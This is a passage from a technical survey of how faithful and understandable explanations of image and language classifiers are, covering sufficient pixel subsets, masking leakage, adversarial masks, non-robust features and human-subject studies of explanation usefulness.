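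Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, raise a more serious objection. They used the gradient-based search on vision transformers, but set it to preserve a randomly chosen label instead of the network's prediction. For each of four pictures, they tried five labels, including "gibbon", "shovel" and "Australian terrier", and in all 20 cases the search found pixels that made the network more than 90% confident in the random label. The pixels that are sufficient for "shovel" can't explain why the network gave the whole picture a different label, so the pixels that are sufficient for the right label might not explain that prediction either.

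This is less surprising given that there are more than $10^{86}$ ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024, so a search that tests its choices on the network has many chances to find combinations with strange effects. Four pictures can't show that every subset is this arbitrary. It would help to know whether the network's actual answer needs far fewer pixels than a random label does, as one would expect if the search were finding real evidence.

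A sufficient input subset is thus a faithful explanation of a narrow fact, that these pixels on a plain background produce this answer. It also scores very well on insertion. A map can rank pixels in the reverse of the order in which the search masked them. If the probability then reaches 0.99 after 2.5% of the pixels are inserted and stays there, the area under the curve is at least 0.96. The single pixel from the dog picture fails this kind of test. But the subset may score badly on deletion, because a picture can contain several sufficient subsets with no pixels in common, and removing one leaves the others intact.

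### Are the patterns in the data or in the choice of pixels?

Carter and colleagues argue that the subsets are real patterns in the data. Their main evidence is the fourth row of the table, where new networks were trained on the selected pixels of the training pictures and tested on the selected pixels of the test pictures. On ImageNet, an Inception v3 trained this way on a tenth of each picture was 71.4% accurate. If the original network had merely been overconfident about meaningless dots, a new network should have learned nothing from them.

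But a trained network selected those dots, so their positions may reveal its answer. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, illustrate this with the task of classifying pictures by whether an object is on the left or the right. A good attribution map marks the object, so the tester masks pixels on that side. A new network trained on the masked pictures can then classify every one correctly from the position of the mask, even though the object is gone.

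They divide the information in a masked picture $x'$ about its class $C$ into three parts:

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another, and $M$ is the mask, the list of removed positions. The first term on the right is the information the remaining pixels add once the mask is known. The second is the information the mask provides by itself. The third subtracts the part of the mask's information that cannot be recovered from the masked picture. If the tester fills every removed pixel with the same colour, a network can detect exactly which pixels are missing, so the third term is zero and all of the mask's information is counted.

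This leakage can be large. Rong and colleagues made masks for CIFAR-10 pictures with several attribution methods and trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, without any of the pictures' colours. With the most revealing masks, the network was almost 80% accurate, compared with 85% for one trained on the full pictures. They therefore recommend filling each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the removed pixels hard to detect.

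This also removed much of the disagreement between faithfulness tests. One test removes the most important pixels first, and another removes the least important first. When a fixed colour replaced the removed pixels, the two tests' rankings of eight attribution methods were almost uncorrelated (−0.01 after retraining). With the new filling, the correlation was 0.61. Retraining also became almost unnecessary, and skipping it cut computing time by about 99%. Researchers still use testing with the new filling, called ROAD, to check for leakage, as in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026).

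Backward selection has both features that cause the problem. It chooses pixels for their effect on the network's answer, and it fills the rest with a fixed colour. Carter and colleagues preserved the network's answer rather than the true label so that the selection wouldn't correct the network's mistakes. But the network is right 92% to 95% of the time, so positions that reveal its answer also reveal the true label nearly as often.

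Carter and colleagues' results contain a sign of leakage. ResNet20 is 92.5% accurate on whole pictures, but it was 94.9% accurate when trained and tested on only the 5% of pixels chosen by ResNet18, a better network. ResNet18 is 95.2% accurate on whole pictures, but only 92.5% accurate on the pixels that ResNet20 chose. VGG16 also scored 94.9% with ResNet18's pixels and 92.5% with ResNet20's. In each case, the accuracy is close to what the network that chose the pixels achieves on whole pictures. Carter and colleagues take this as evidence that the subsets contain signals that any network design can use, but it would also happen if the new networks had simply learned to recover the first network's answer.

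The random pixels provide a cleaner test, because their positions did not depend on any network. New networks trained on them reached 50% to 54% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about five times the rate of guessing. On ImageNet, a random tenth of each picture gave 64.5% accuracy, not far below the 71.4% for selected pixels. When the correct class only had to be among the network's five best guesses, the random pixels did slightly better, at 85.4% against 83.7%. Scattered pixels therefore contain a lot of real information about the class. We don't know whether people could use it, because the volunteers saw no random subsets. They might well recognise something in a tenth of an ImageNet picture, which is nearly 9,000 pixels.

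The retraining experiment therefore rules out the idea that the subsets work only because one network is overconfident. Some rule connects the selected pixels to the label, and it holds for new pictures. The experiment doesn't show how much of that rule was in the photographs and how much the selection added. Training a network only on the positions of the selected pixels would help separate the two, but Carter and colleagues didn't do this. They tested their retrained networks on whole pictures from the test set, where both ResNets scored about 21% and VGG16 scored 42%. Those scores are hard to interpret because a whole picture looks nothing like the 51 pixels on which the networks had trained.

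### Questions cut to a single word

Language models can behave in a similar way. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) used a method they call input reduction, repeatedly removing the least important word from a model's input as long as its answer stayed the same. Given a paragraph about Nikola Tesla, one model correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" When they cut the question to "did", the model gave the same answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

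Feng and colleagues tried three tasks: answering questions about a paragraph, answering questions about a picture, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The shortened inputs averaged between 1.5 and 2.3 words. The researchers then gave people 200 examples from each task that the models had answered correctly. On the paragraph questions, people scored 80.6 out of 100 with the full question and 31.7 with the shortened one. On the picture questions, their accuracy fell from 76.1% to 40.6%. When shown a shortened input beside one with the same number of randomly chosen words, people preferred each about equally often.

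In one example, a paragraph described where two American football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, had practised, and the question asked about the Broncos. The procedure removed the word "Broncos" first, so readers could no longer tell which team the question meant. The model's confidence still stayed around 0.9 as the question shrank to "Where did practice Super?"

Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, because nobody had trained the models to be unsure about nonsense. The models may also have learned real patterns, such as which phrases in a paragraph are usually answers. In both question-answering tasks, the model still had the entire paragraph or picture. Feng and colleagues didn't check for such patterns. These small models from 2018 are also a poor guide to how current language models behave.

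The word "did" also shows that an explanation can use familiar words and still be uninformative. Everyone knows the word, but it is hardly more helpful than a single pixel for understanding the model's answer.

### Masks that work as attacks

Some methods look directly for the smallest part of a picture that decides the answer. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, give each pixel a mask value between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the pixel, 0 replaces it completely and values in between blend the two. To find what the network can't do without, they solve

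$$m^* = \underset{m}{\operatorname{argmin}} \;\; \lambda\,\|\mathbf{1}-m\|_1 + f_c\big(\Phi(x;m)\big)$$

where $\Phi(x;m)$ is the masked picture and $f_c$ is the network's score for the class. The first term penalises the mask for the total amount it removes, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. They can also search for the smallest part that preserves the answer.

An attack can incur a smaller penalty than deleting the object itself. Suppose a cat covers a fifth of a picture and the replacement colour is black. Deleting the whole cat gives an average penalty of 0.2 per pixel, before multiplying by $\lambda$. A mask that leaves half the pixels unchanged and has a value of 0.97 at the other half gives an average penalty of only 0.015. It darkens a white pixel by nearly 8 levels out of 255, about the usual limit for attacks that alter the whole of a CIFAR-10 picture. If some pattern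 of such small changes stops the network from classifying the picture as a cat, that pattern gets a better score under the formula than deleting the cat.

Unaltered images can also yield faithful explanations that people cannot read. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, show a mask that changes a picture almost invisibly but stops the network from recognising a tabby cat. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the search added swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it left a pole in place and added sharp patterns to the sky. Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, started from a blank picture and restored parts of a photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard, until the network classified the result as a limousine.

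Dabkowski and Gal say such masks explain very little and should be avoided. Fong and Vedaldi accept that the patterns are informative, since they reveal part of how the network behaves. But they want to know how it behaves under normal conditions, and such patterns almost never occur in natural pictures, so they make the masks smoother. Still, the strange mask is a correct solution to the problem as stated and scores better than the mask a person would have drawn, so anyone who rejects it needs a reason other than the score.

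Carter and colleagues distinguish their subsets from attacks because the subsets keep the original pixels. The search can keep or remove a pixel but can't change its shade. The shovels that Chefer and colleagues found show that this restriction doesn't prevent artificial evidence, since choosing which real pixels to keep was enough to produce any label they tried.

### Features that people cannot perceive

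*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that networks rely on patterns that people can't see but that do predict the class. Training rewards only accuracy, so a tail or a pair of ears has no advantage over any other pattern that predicts the label equally well.

They define a feature as any function $h$ that turns a picture into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

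$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot h(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after an attacker has made the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each picture:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot h(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Suppose a feature's agreement with the label averages 0.3. If the permitted changes can lower that agreement by at most 0.1, the average stays at or above 0.2 and the feature is robust. If they can always lower it by 0.5, the average falls to −0.2 and the feature is non-robust, although it still works well on unaltered images.

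Ilyas and colleagues conclude from this that if a network uses non-robust features, a method that makes its explanations look sensible to people must hide some of what the network uses. They say that getting explanations that are both faithful and meaningful to people also requires changing how the network is trained.

This argument's first step is sound. If an attacker can reverse a feature with a change that nobody notices, two pictures can look the same to a person and differ in that feature, so the person can't be seeing it. But people understand many things that they can't see unaided. An explanation could magnify the pattern or describe it in words, such as "faint stripes two pixels apart". The argument therefore works best against explanations that only highlight parts of the picture. It also doesn't show whether a readable explanation leaves out most of what determined an answer or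 very little of it.

To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues changed each training picture's pixels slightly so that an ordinary network would assign it to another class they had chosen, and then labelled the picture with that class. In one version, all pictures of a class got the same wrong label, so every dog might be labelled "frog" while still looking like a dog. A new network that learned what dogs look like from these pictures would answer "frog" for real dogs. Yet the new network classified many ordinary test pictures correctly, so it must have learned from the tiny changes, and what it learned must also be present in ordinary pictures.

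Ilyas and colleagues tested their new network on ordinary photographs that no other network had processed. In Carter and colleagues' retraining, the first network also selected the pixels from the test pictures, which could have revealed its answers. The relabelling experiment is therefore better evidence that networks use real patterns invisible to people, although it doesn't show that Carter and colleagues' subsets consist of such patterns.

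Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network can't learn anything useful, so non-robust features don't explain every attack. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, and claim only that such features exist and are enough to make networks vulnerable. Goh pointed out that their definition of non-robust features would also cover a robust feature mixed with useless noise. They agree that it is too broad, but reply that a network trained on such mixtures wouldn't have succeeded on the ordinary test pictures.

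Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the relabelling experiment and again found that the new networks did well above chance on ordinary test pictures. They used ResNets, so their result doesn't show whether the same is true of vision transformers. They also separated the two kinds of attack. An attack that exploits a pattern in the data should affect other networks trained on the same data, while an "adversarial bug" is a blind spot of one particular network. They trained four more networks of the same design and measured

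$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x_{src}) \,\|\, \tilde f(x_{adv})\big)}{\rho}$$

where $\tilde f$ is the average output of the four networks, $x_{src}$ and $x_{adv}$ are the original and attacked pictures, and $JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The divisor $\rho$ is the average distance between ordinary pictures from the two classes. A value near 1 means the four networks respond as if the picture had really changed class. A value near 0 means the attack hardly affects them.

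Both kinds were common. The weakest attacks often exploited bugs, while stronger ones mostly changed patterns that the other networks used too. Attacks that exploited bugs were also easier to disrupt. When Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the attacked pictures, ordinary attacks still produced the attacker's chosen answer 95% of the time, but for attacks designed not to affect other networks, the network went back to its original answer on 86% of the pictures.

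By this standard, many of Carter and colleagues' subsets look more like bugs than features, since a second ResNet18 classified only about a quarter of them correctly. The comparison is loose, because Crawford and colleagues studied small changes to whole pictures, and neither ResNet18 had trained on anything like 51 dots on a plain background. But if it holds, even a person who learned to read these subsets would have to start again whenever someone retrained the network on the same data.

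## Do explanations with better faithfulness scores help people more?

Faithfulness scores are calculated without testing people, so only an experiment with people can show whether explanations with better scores are more helpful. In 2021, Colin and colleagues measured the faithfulness and usefulness of six attribution methods. The methods with better faithfulness scores were no more useful, and may have been slightly less so. Other experiments have also found that explanations often help people very little, but most didn't measure faithfulness.

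### Learning to predict a classifier

In each round of the experiment, a participant studies five pictures, each with the network's answer and, in most groups, a map. The participant then sees seven new pictures without maps and predicts which of two answers the network will give for each. Over three rounds, the participant studies 15 pictures and makes 21 predictions. The pictures studied in the current round remain available on the screen, so the test doesn't depend on memory.

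The test pictures have no maps that could reveal the answer, so participants have to work out a rule from the first pictures that also holds for new ones. In two of the three tasks, the network misclassified half the pictures, so someone who named the animal correctly every time would score only 50%.

A map might also help just by making people look more closely, so one group saw a control map, which highlights eye-catching parts of a picture without using the classifier. Another group saw no maps. Each person was in only one group, so nobody gained practice under one condition before trying another.

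The overall Utility score combines the Utility-$K$ ratios from the three rounds. With $a_K$ for people's accuracy after studying $K$ pictures with maps and $b_K$ for their accuracy without maps, the score is

$$\text{Utility} = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{a_5}{b_5} + \frac{a_{10}}{b_{10}} + \frac{a_{15}}{b_{15}}\right)$$

Colin and colleagues call the overall score an area under a curve, but their published figures match this simple average. For example, people who saw Grad-CAM maps of huskies and wolves predicted 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of the network's answers in the three rounds. Without maps, people predicted 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9%. The three ratios are 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34, and their average is 1.34.

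The researchers recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed data from the 723 who passed their screening. This left eight groups of about 30 people for each task.

### Helpful for huskies and leaves, but not for foxes

In the first task, the network had learned from a biased set of pictures to tell huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second used leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. The third used kit foxes and red foxes, which a standard ImageNet network often confuses. The table gives the Utility scores. An asterisk means the method was significantly better than no map.

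| Map shown while studying | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (ignores the network) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Saliency (plain gradient) | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad (gradient averaged over noisy copies) | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

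Some maps can teach people how a network behaves. But no method helped with foxes, and a method's success in one task didn't reliably predict its success in another. Saliency tied for last among the six methods on huskies and for first on leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that how well a method works depends on the size of the feature the network uses. Saliency, which is a plain gradient, breaks a large area of snow into scattered dots, but it can pick out the veins or the edge of a leaf. Grad-CAM produces blurry patches, which show snow better than veins.

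The scores are hard to compare across tasks. People without maps already predicted 75% of the network's answers for leaves, so even perfect predictions would give a score of only 1.33. For huskies, the maximum was 1.63. The best maps removed about 54% of people's errors for huskies and about 40% for leaves, so the two tasks differ less than their scores do. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), which re-analyses several experiments with people, also found that tasks differ substantially in how much explanations can add to what people can do alone. It recommends testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that supply what they lack.

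The maps failed to help on foxes even though people had plenty of room to improve. Without maps, they correctly predicted only about 60% of the network's answers.

### What did the useful maps have in common?

Colin and colleagues first used deletion to check whether the more useful maps were also more faithful. Nothing distinctive in the fox maps' faithfulness scores could explain why those maps failed. In the other two tasks, faithfulness and usefulness were only weakly related, possibly negatively, and some of the least useful methods scored among the best on faithfulness. Two other metrics, insertion and μFidelity, predicted usefulness no better.

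Colin and colleagues warn that focusing too heavily on faithfulness seems to make explanations less useful, but their data are too limited to show this. They compared six methods in two tasks, which gives only twelve data points. In the leaf task, people's average accuracy was between 82.6% and 85.0% for five of the six methods. With 30 people answering 21 questions each, the sampling error of each average is at least 1.5 percentage points, so much of the ranking may be due to chance, and no metric could have predicted it well. The deletion scores are uncertain too, since Picard and colleagues found that changing the baseline value can reorder attribution methods. The safer conclusion is that a good deletion score was no reason to expect a map to be useful.

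The second candidate was complexity. The ideal measure was Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given map, but it can't be computed in general. The researchers instead used the map's size as a JPEG file, because simple pictures compress well. For huskies, simplicity correlated strongly with usefulness. For leaves, the result was inconclusive. The maps of foxes were no more complex than the others, so complexity can't explain why they failed. A measure based on file size would also rate the one-pixel explanation of the dog picture as nearly ideal.

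The third candidate was how similar the highlighted regions looked in the two classes, since a map doesn't show which feature of a region matters. Colin and colleagues cut out the regions each method marked as most important and compared them across the two classes using LPIPS, a distance metric that approximates human judgements of similarity. They subtracted the distance from 1 so that a higher score means more similar regions.

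Similarity between the highlighted regions was the best of the three predictors. For huskies and wolves, maps were more useful when the regions were less alike, from Grad-CAM (similarity 0.24, Utility 1.34) to gradient times input (similarity 0.31, Utility 1.06). The fox maps all had high similarity scores, between 0.38 and 0.41. Colin and colleagues suggest that above some similarity threshold, a map may no longer be useful, however faithful or simple it is.

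The result for integrated gradients on leaves counts against a strict threshold. Its similarity score was 0.41, as high as that of any fox map, but it still helped people significantly. Three tasks are also too few to separate the similarity of the regions from everything else that made the foxes difficult. The explanation is plausible, but testing it properly would require using the same network on many pairs of classes, from very different to nearly identical.

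The experiment has other limits. All six methods produce attribution maps, the participants were not experts, and every task had only two answers. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that the best explanation for a novice may not be the best for an expert. Fifteen examples may also be too few to learn a subtle rule. Fel later concluded that attribution maps are good enough for finding biases in simple cases. This fits the husky result but goes a little beyond what one task can establish.

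### Maps that contain the answer

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) provide stronger evidence in *HIVE* that faithfulness isn't enough. They ran 19 studies with 50 people each, testing four ways of explaining image classifiers. One was BagNet, a network whose design makes its heat maps faithful. For each class, BagNet maps the evidence from small patches of a picture and adds up the values in the map. Its answer is the class with the highest total.

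The researchers showed people four of these maps for the same photograph of a bird, without the species names, and asked which one explained the network's answer. To answer correctly, people only had to pick the map with the most red and the least blue. They chose correctly 50.4% of the time when the network was right about the bird and 30.0% when it was wrong, compared with 25% for guessing.

These maps are certainly faithful, because their totals determine the answer. People could also see them during the test, so nobody had to learn a rule or remember anything. But the maps for the four leading classes looked much the same, and people can't add up thousands of shades of colour by eye, so they often couldn't extract the information the maps contained.

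The two other kinds of explanation, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, compare parts of a picture with small patches from training pictures, called prototypes. People could see each comparison, but they didn't judge similarity the way the networks did. For ProtoTree, the correlation between people's ratings and the network's similarity scores was only 0.06. Kim and colleagues also asked people to pick the correct class from four options using ProtoTree's explanations. People were right 33.8% of the time, though the network had classified all these pictures correctly.

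Two papers question how fairly HIVE treats these methods. Colin and colleagues object that it simplified the more complicated explanations before showing them to people, although complexity is one of the things a test should measure. The full ProtoTree has 511 decision points, but participants had to make only the last two decisions. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes HIVE for hiding the numerical strength of each match, which the networks use, and for relying on fine-grained ratings of vague concepts. Both objections are reasonable, but neither affects the BagNet result.

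An earlier experiment, in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), also tested whether people could tell from attribution maps what a network relied on. Its networks could classify a photograph from either its contents or a caption printed on it, and they relied mainly on the contents. Fifty people looked at two kinds of attribution map and judged whether the contents or the caption mattered more to the network. They were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, and were about as likely to feel very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

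### Catching the network's mistakes

People often need an explanation to decide whether to accept a network's answer, rather than to predict its next one. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested this use with 320 lay people. Each participant saw a picture with the network's answer and its confidence, then judged whether the answer was right. Participants in most groups also saw one kind of explanation. The network had classified a third of the pictures correctly and made ordinary mistakes on another third. The remaining third were adversarial, with tiny changes spread over the whole picture. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements.

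| Shown with the answer and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, the attribution maps made little difference to people's performance. For dog breeds, Extremal Perturbation made people significantly worse at the task. This method searches for a small part of the picture that makes the network as confident as possible in its answer, so it optimises something close to what insertion measures. Nguyen and colleagues didn't compute insertion scores, but their result is a reason not to assume that such a search produces helpful explanations.

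The map that ignores the classifier highlights the main object in the picture. It did about as well as Grad-CAM, which suggests that Grad-CAM's information about the network was of little use in this task. When Nguyen and colleagues adjusted the mix of pictures to match the original ImageNet collection and left out the adversarial ones, people who saw only the network's confidence were right 84.8% of the time, compared with up to 88.8% for people who also saw a heat map. But people who saw the map that ignores the classifier also did better than those who saw only the confidence. Drawing attention to an object can help someone check a label without showing what the network based its answer on.

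The adversarial pictures come closest to the altered dog picture, although the attack changed every pixel slightly instead of one pixel a lot. For ImageNet classes, explanations did no harm and the three training pictures helped, but for dog breeds, any explanation tended to make people accept the network's wrong answer. The difference probably comes from what people already know, since almost anyone can see without an explanation that a dog isn't a ship, but few people can tell one mountain dog from another.

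People also tend to accept wrong answers about pictures that aren't adversarial. When Kim and colleagues showed people a network's answer for a bird with a Grad-CAM map, they believed 72.4% of the correct answers and 67.2% of the wrong ones. The explanations made the answers seem plausible but did little to help people tell which were right.

Both teams also compared people's performance with automatic localisation scores, which measure how well a map matches a box that a person drew around the object. The correlations were close to zero, with Nguyen and colleagues' ranging from −0.12 to 0.22. Kim and colleagues present these results as consistent with those of Colin and colleagues, but the two sets of scores measure different properties. The results show that localisation scores don't predict usefulness, but not whether deletion or insertion scores do.

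Even among machine-learning researchers, heat maps did worse than similar training pictures. In a small follow-up with 11 researchers, the five who used Grad-CAM heat maps judged 68.0% of the answers correctly, compared with 76.7% for the six who saw the pictures.

### Showing people the smallest change

A decisive pixel is the smallest change to a picture that changes the model's answer. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested a similar explanation for text and tables. Their "decision boundary" method looks for an input that gets a different answer with as few changed words or table entries as it can find, then shows the steps leading to that input.

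They compared this method with four others, including LIME, in tests with 32 undergraduates. Some networks classified film reviews as positive or negative, and others predicted from a table of personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In one test, participants predicted the network's answers for new inputs, studied explanations of earlier examples, and then predicted the same answers again. In the other, participants predicted how the network would respond to an altered input, first without and then with an explanation of its original answer.

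When people saw the smallest change, their accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher for tables and 1.9 points lower for film reviews. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the margins of error were between 10 and 13 points, so the method could have been quite helpful or quite harmful.

One of their examples shows why such an explanation may not carry over to other inputs. The network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The explanation showed that the rating would become negative if "bittersweet", "form" and "rich" became "sappy", "link" and "unique". Participants then had to predict the rating of a different variation, in which the film was "teary" and "vibrant with devoid events". The rating was negative, but it is hard to see how anyone could have worked this out from the explanation. Across all the methods, people who had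 seen an explanation made only 7 correct predictions out of 13 for this sentence. A single-pixel explanation wouldn't even give people familiar words to reason from.

Across all the data, only two results were clearly positive. LIME raised accuracy on tables by 11.3 points, and explanations that compared the input with a typical example raised accuracy on altered inputs by 9.5 points. Hase and Bansal published 20 such estimates, so about one would probably have passed the usual significance test by chance. Colin and colleagues also point out that participants always saw the inputs without explanations first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Hase and Bansal called their results uncertain. They didn't measure faithfulness, so their experiment can't show whether more faithful methods helped more.

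### Opinions are a poor substitute

Hase and Bansal tested what people learned from explanations and also asked them to rate each one from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system gave its answer. For film reviews, an explanation rated 5 instead of 4 went with a change in participants' accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, so the ratings, though much easier to collect than test results, did not clearly show which explanations helped. People gave some of the highest ratings to a combination of several methods, but it did not clearly improve their accuracy.

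Kim and colleagues found that people rated their own understanding slightly lower once they learned how well they had done. Several said they had expected to do better, and none said they had expected to do worse. The explanations often didn't help much, but people still wanted a network without them to be 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate before they would choose it over one with explanations.

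Researchers still ask people to rate explanations. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether maps gave them enough information to understand the network's decision and whether they trusted its answer. The students did not have to predict an answer, so the study measures plausibility. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) argues against relying on simple satisfaction questionnaires, which it says are common in the current literature.

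Understandability also needs its own test. *ConEx* (2026) describes a study in which 58 people saw a picture with one part highlighted and tried to find the matching explanation among five candidates. They also said which candidates they could recognise and described them in a word or two. This can show whether people grasp what an explanation depicts, but people who do may still be unable to predict the network's answer.

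### Do newer studies find the same gap?

The closest recent test of usefulness is in *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which repeated the Utility test with 465 people. Its explanations are based on concepts, meaning visual patterns that people can recognise. The method finds internal features that are enough to produce the network's answer. It then uses a heat map to find candidate regions of the picture for a feature, and accepts a region only if blurring it switches that feature off.

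These explanations helped people significantly more than two older concept methods, ACE and CRAFT, on huskies and wolves and on otters and beavers. On kit foxes and red foxes, people with no explanations still did best. Explanations had also failed on the old study's fox task, but that task was harder. Without explanations, people predicted about 60% of the network's answers in the old study and 84% to 89% in the new one. Even perfect predictions in the new study would have given a Utility score of only 1.17, so explanations had far less room to help.

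Explanations in words have helped people more. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked people to predict how GPT-4, a language model from 2023, would answer a follow-up question. For example, a participant might see the model's answer to "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" and then predict its answer for a sports car. People predicted more accurately when they also read the model's explanation of its first answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports the same kind of gain when other models make the predictions.

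Hong and Roth's result isn't directly comparable with those for attribution maps, because participants could read the explanation while predicting, and a sentence about how fast cheetahs run may almost give away the next answer. Earlier research also questioned whether such explanations reflect how the model reaches its answers. The explanations may therefore be useful without being very faithful, the reverse of BagNet's maps.

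*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) compared five methods for describing what single neurons in image networks respond to. Online workers marked which pictures contained the thing described, and the ranking of methods based on their answers matched the ranking from an automatic score. But the workers were checking whether the descriptions were accurate, which is close to what the score measured. The study shows that a score can predict human judgements of accuracy, but it doesn't show that accurate descriptions help people predict a network's answers.

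None of these newer studies repeats the comparison between deletion or insertion scores and usefulness. They support the broader finding that explanations help in some tasks and not in others, but the claim that faithfulness scores don't predict usefulness still rests mainly on the six methods Colin and colleagues tested.

### Can an unfaithful explanation help?

Even a true correlation of zero among existing methods wouldn't mean that researchers can ignore faithfulness. Suppose a network tells huskies from wolves by the background, but a map wrongly highlights the animals' faces. Someone who trusts the map will think the network recognises faces and predict that it will name the correct animal every time. If the network is wrong about half the pictures, half of those predictions will be wrong. If people see the maps only before they have to predict, an unfaithful map can lead them to the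 right rule only by luck. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) describes a related assumption behind many tests of faithfulness, that a faithful explanation should let someone reproduce the model's decisions.

The control maps fit this argument. They contained no information about the network, and their Utility scores were 0.95, 1.02 and 0.94. The six attribution methods all use the network's gradients or outputs, so each of their maps has some connection to its behaviour. A map may need some faithfulness to be useful, but once it is faithful enough to point to the right evidence, its usefulness may depend mostly on whether people can tell what that evidence is.

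The argument is weaker when people can see the explanation while making a decision. The map that ignored the classifier helped people check labels, and Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system helped its users by highlighting punctuation whenever it was wrong. Both explanations were unfaithful, but they didn't help just by luck. People need faithful explanations to learn how a network behaves, but not for every task where an explanation might be useful.

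A more complete explanation can be too much to take in, so the argument also doesn't show that more faithfulness is always better. BagNet's maps keep everything that determines the answer, yet people often couldn't tell which answer the maps supported.

None of these experiments tested explanations that mark a single pixel. If the Utility test used them, a participant would study 15 altered pictures, each with one marked pixel. The participant would probably do no better than someone who had seen the control maps, unless the marked pixels shared a position or colour that also mattered in the new pictures.

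## Can understandability be scored without asking people?

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for scores that a computer can calculate. A good score would be low for the decisive pixel in the dog picture, which is easy to read but teaches people little. It would also be low for a map that is easy to read but false, such as one that highlights huskies' faces when the network relies on the snow. Some scores use a second model in place of the human reader, and these are misleading if the model can use explanations that people can't understand.

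### Measuring the size of an explanation

The simplest approach is to count. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, use the number of features with a nonzero score as a measure of complexity. But a map with one large score and 1,023 tiny ones then counts as 1,024 features. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, use each feature's share of the total score instead, and define complexity as the entropy of the shares:

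$$p_i = \frac{|\phi_i|}{\sum_{j=1}^{d} |\phi_j|}, \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the score of feature $i$, and $d$ is the number of features. Lower entropy means a simpler explanation. Bhatt and colleagues use natural logarithms, but base 2 gives the entropy in bits. If one pixel has half the total score and two others have a quarter each, the entropy is 1.5 bits.

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, measure sparseness with the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. Sort the absolute scores from the smallest, $v_{(1)}$, to the largest, $v_{(d)}$, and let $\|v\|_1$ be their sum. Then

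$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{v_{(k)}}{\|v\|_1}\left(\frac{d-k+\tfrac{1}{2}}{d}\right)$$

A high $G$ means that a few features hold most of the total. If a map gives the same score to $m$ pixels and zero to the rest, the two formulas reduce to $H = \log_2 m$ and $G = 1 - m/d$. The table applies them to such maps of a 1,024-pixel picture.

| Marked pixels | Number | Entropy (bits) | Gini index |
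|---|---|---|---|
| One decisive pixel | 1 | 0 | 0.999 |
| Scattered dots | 51 | 5.7 | 0.950 |
| The dog | 300 | 8.2 | 0.707 |
| Random pixels | 300 | 8.2 | 0.707 |
| The whole picture | 1,024 | 10 | 0 |

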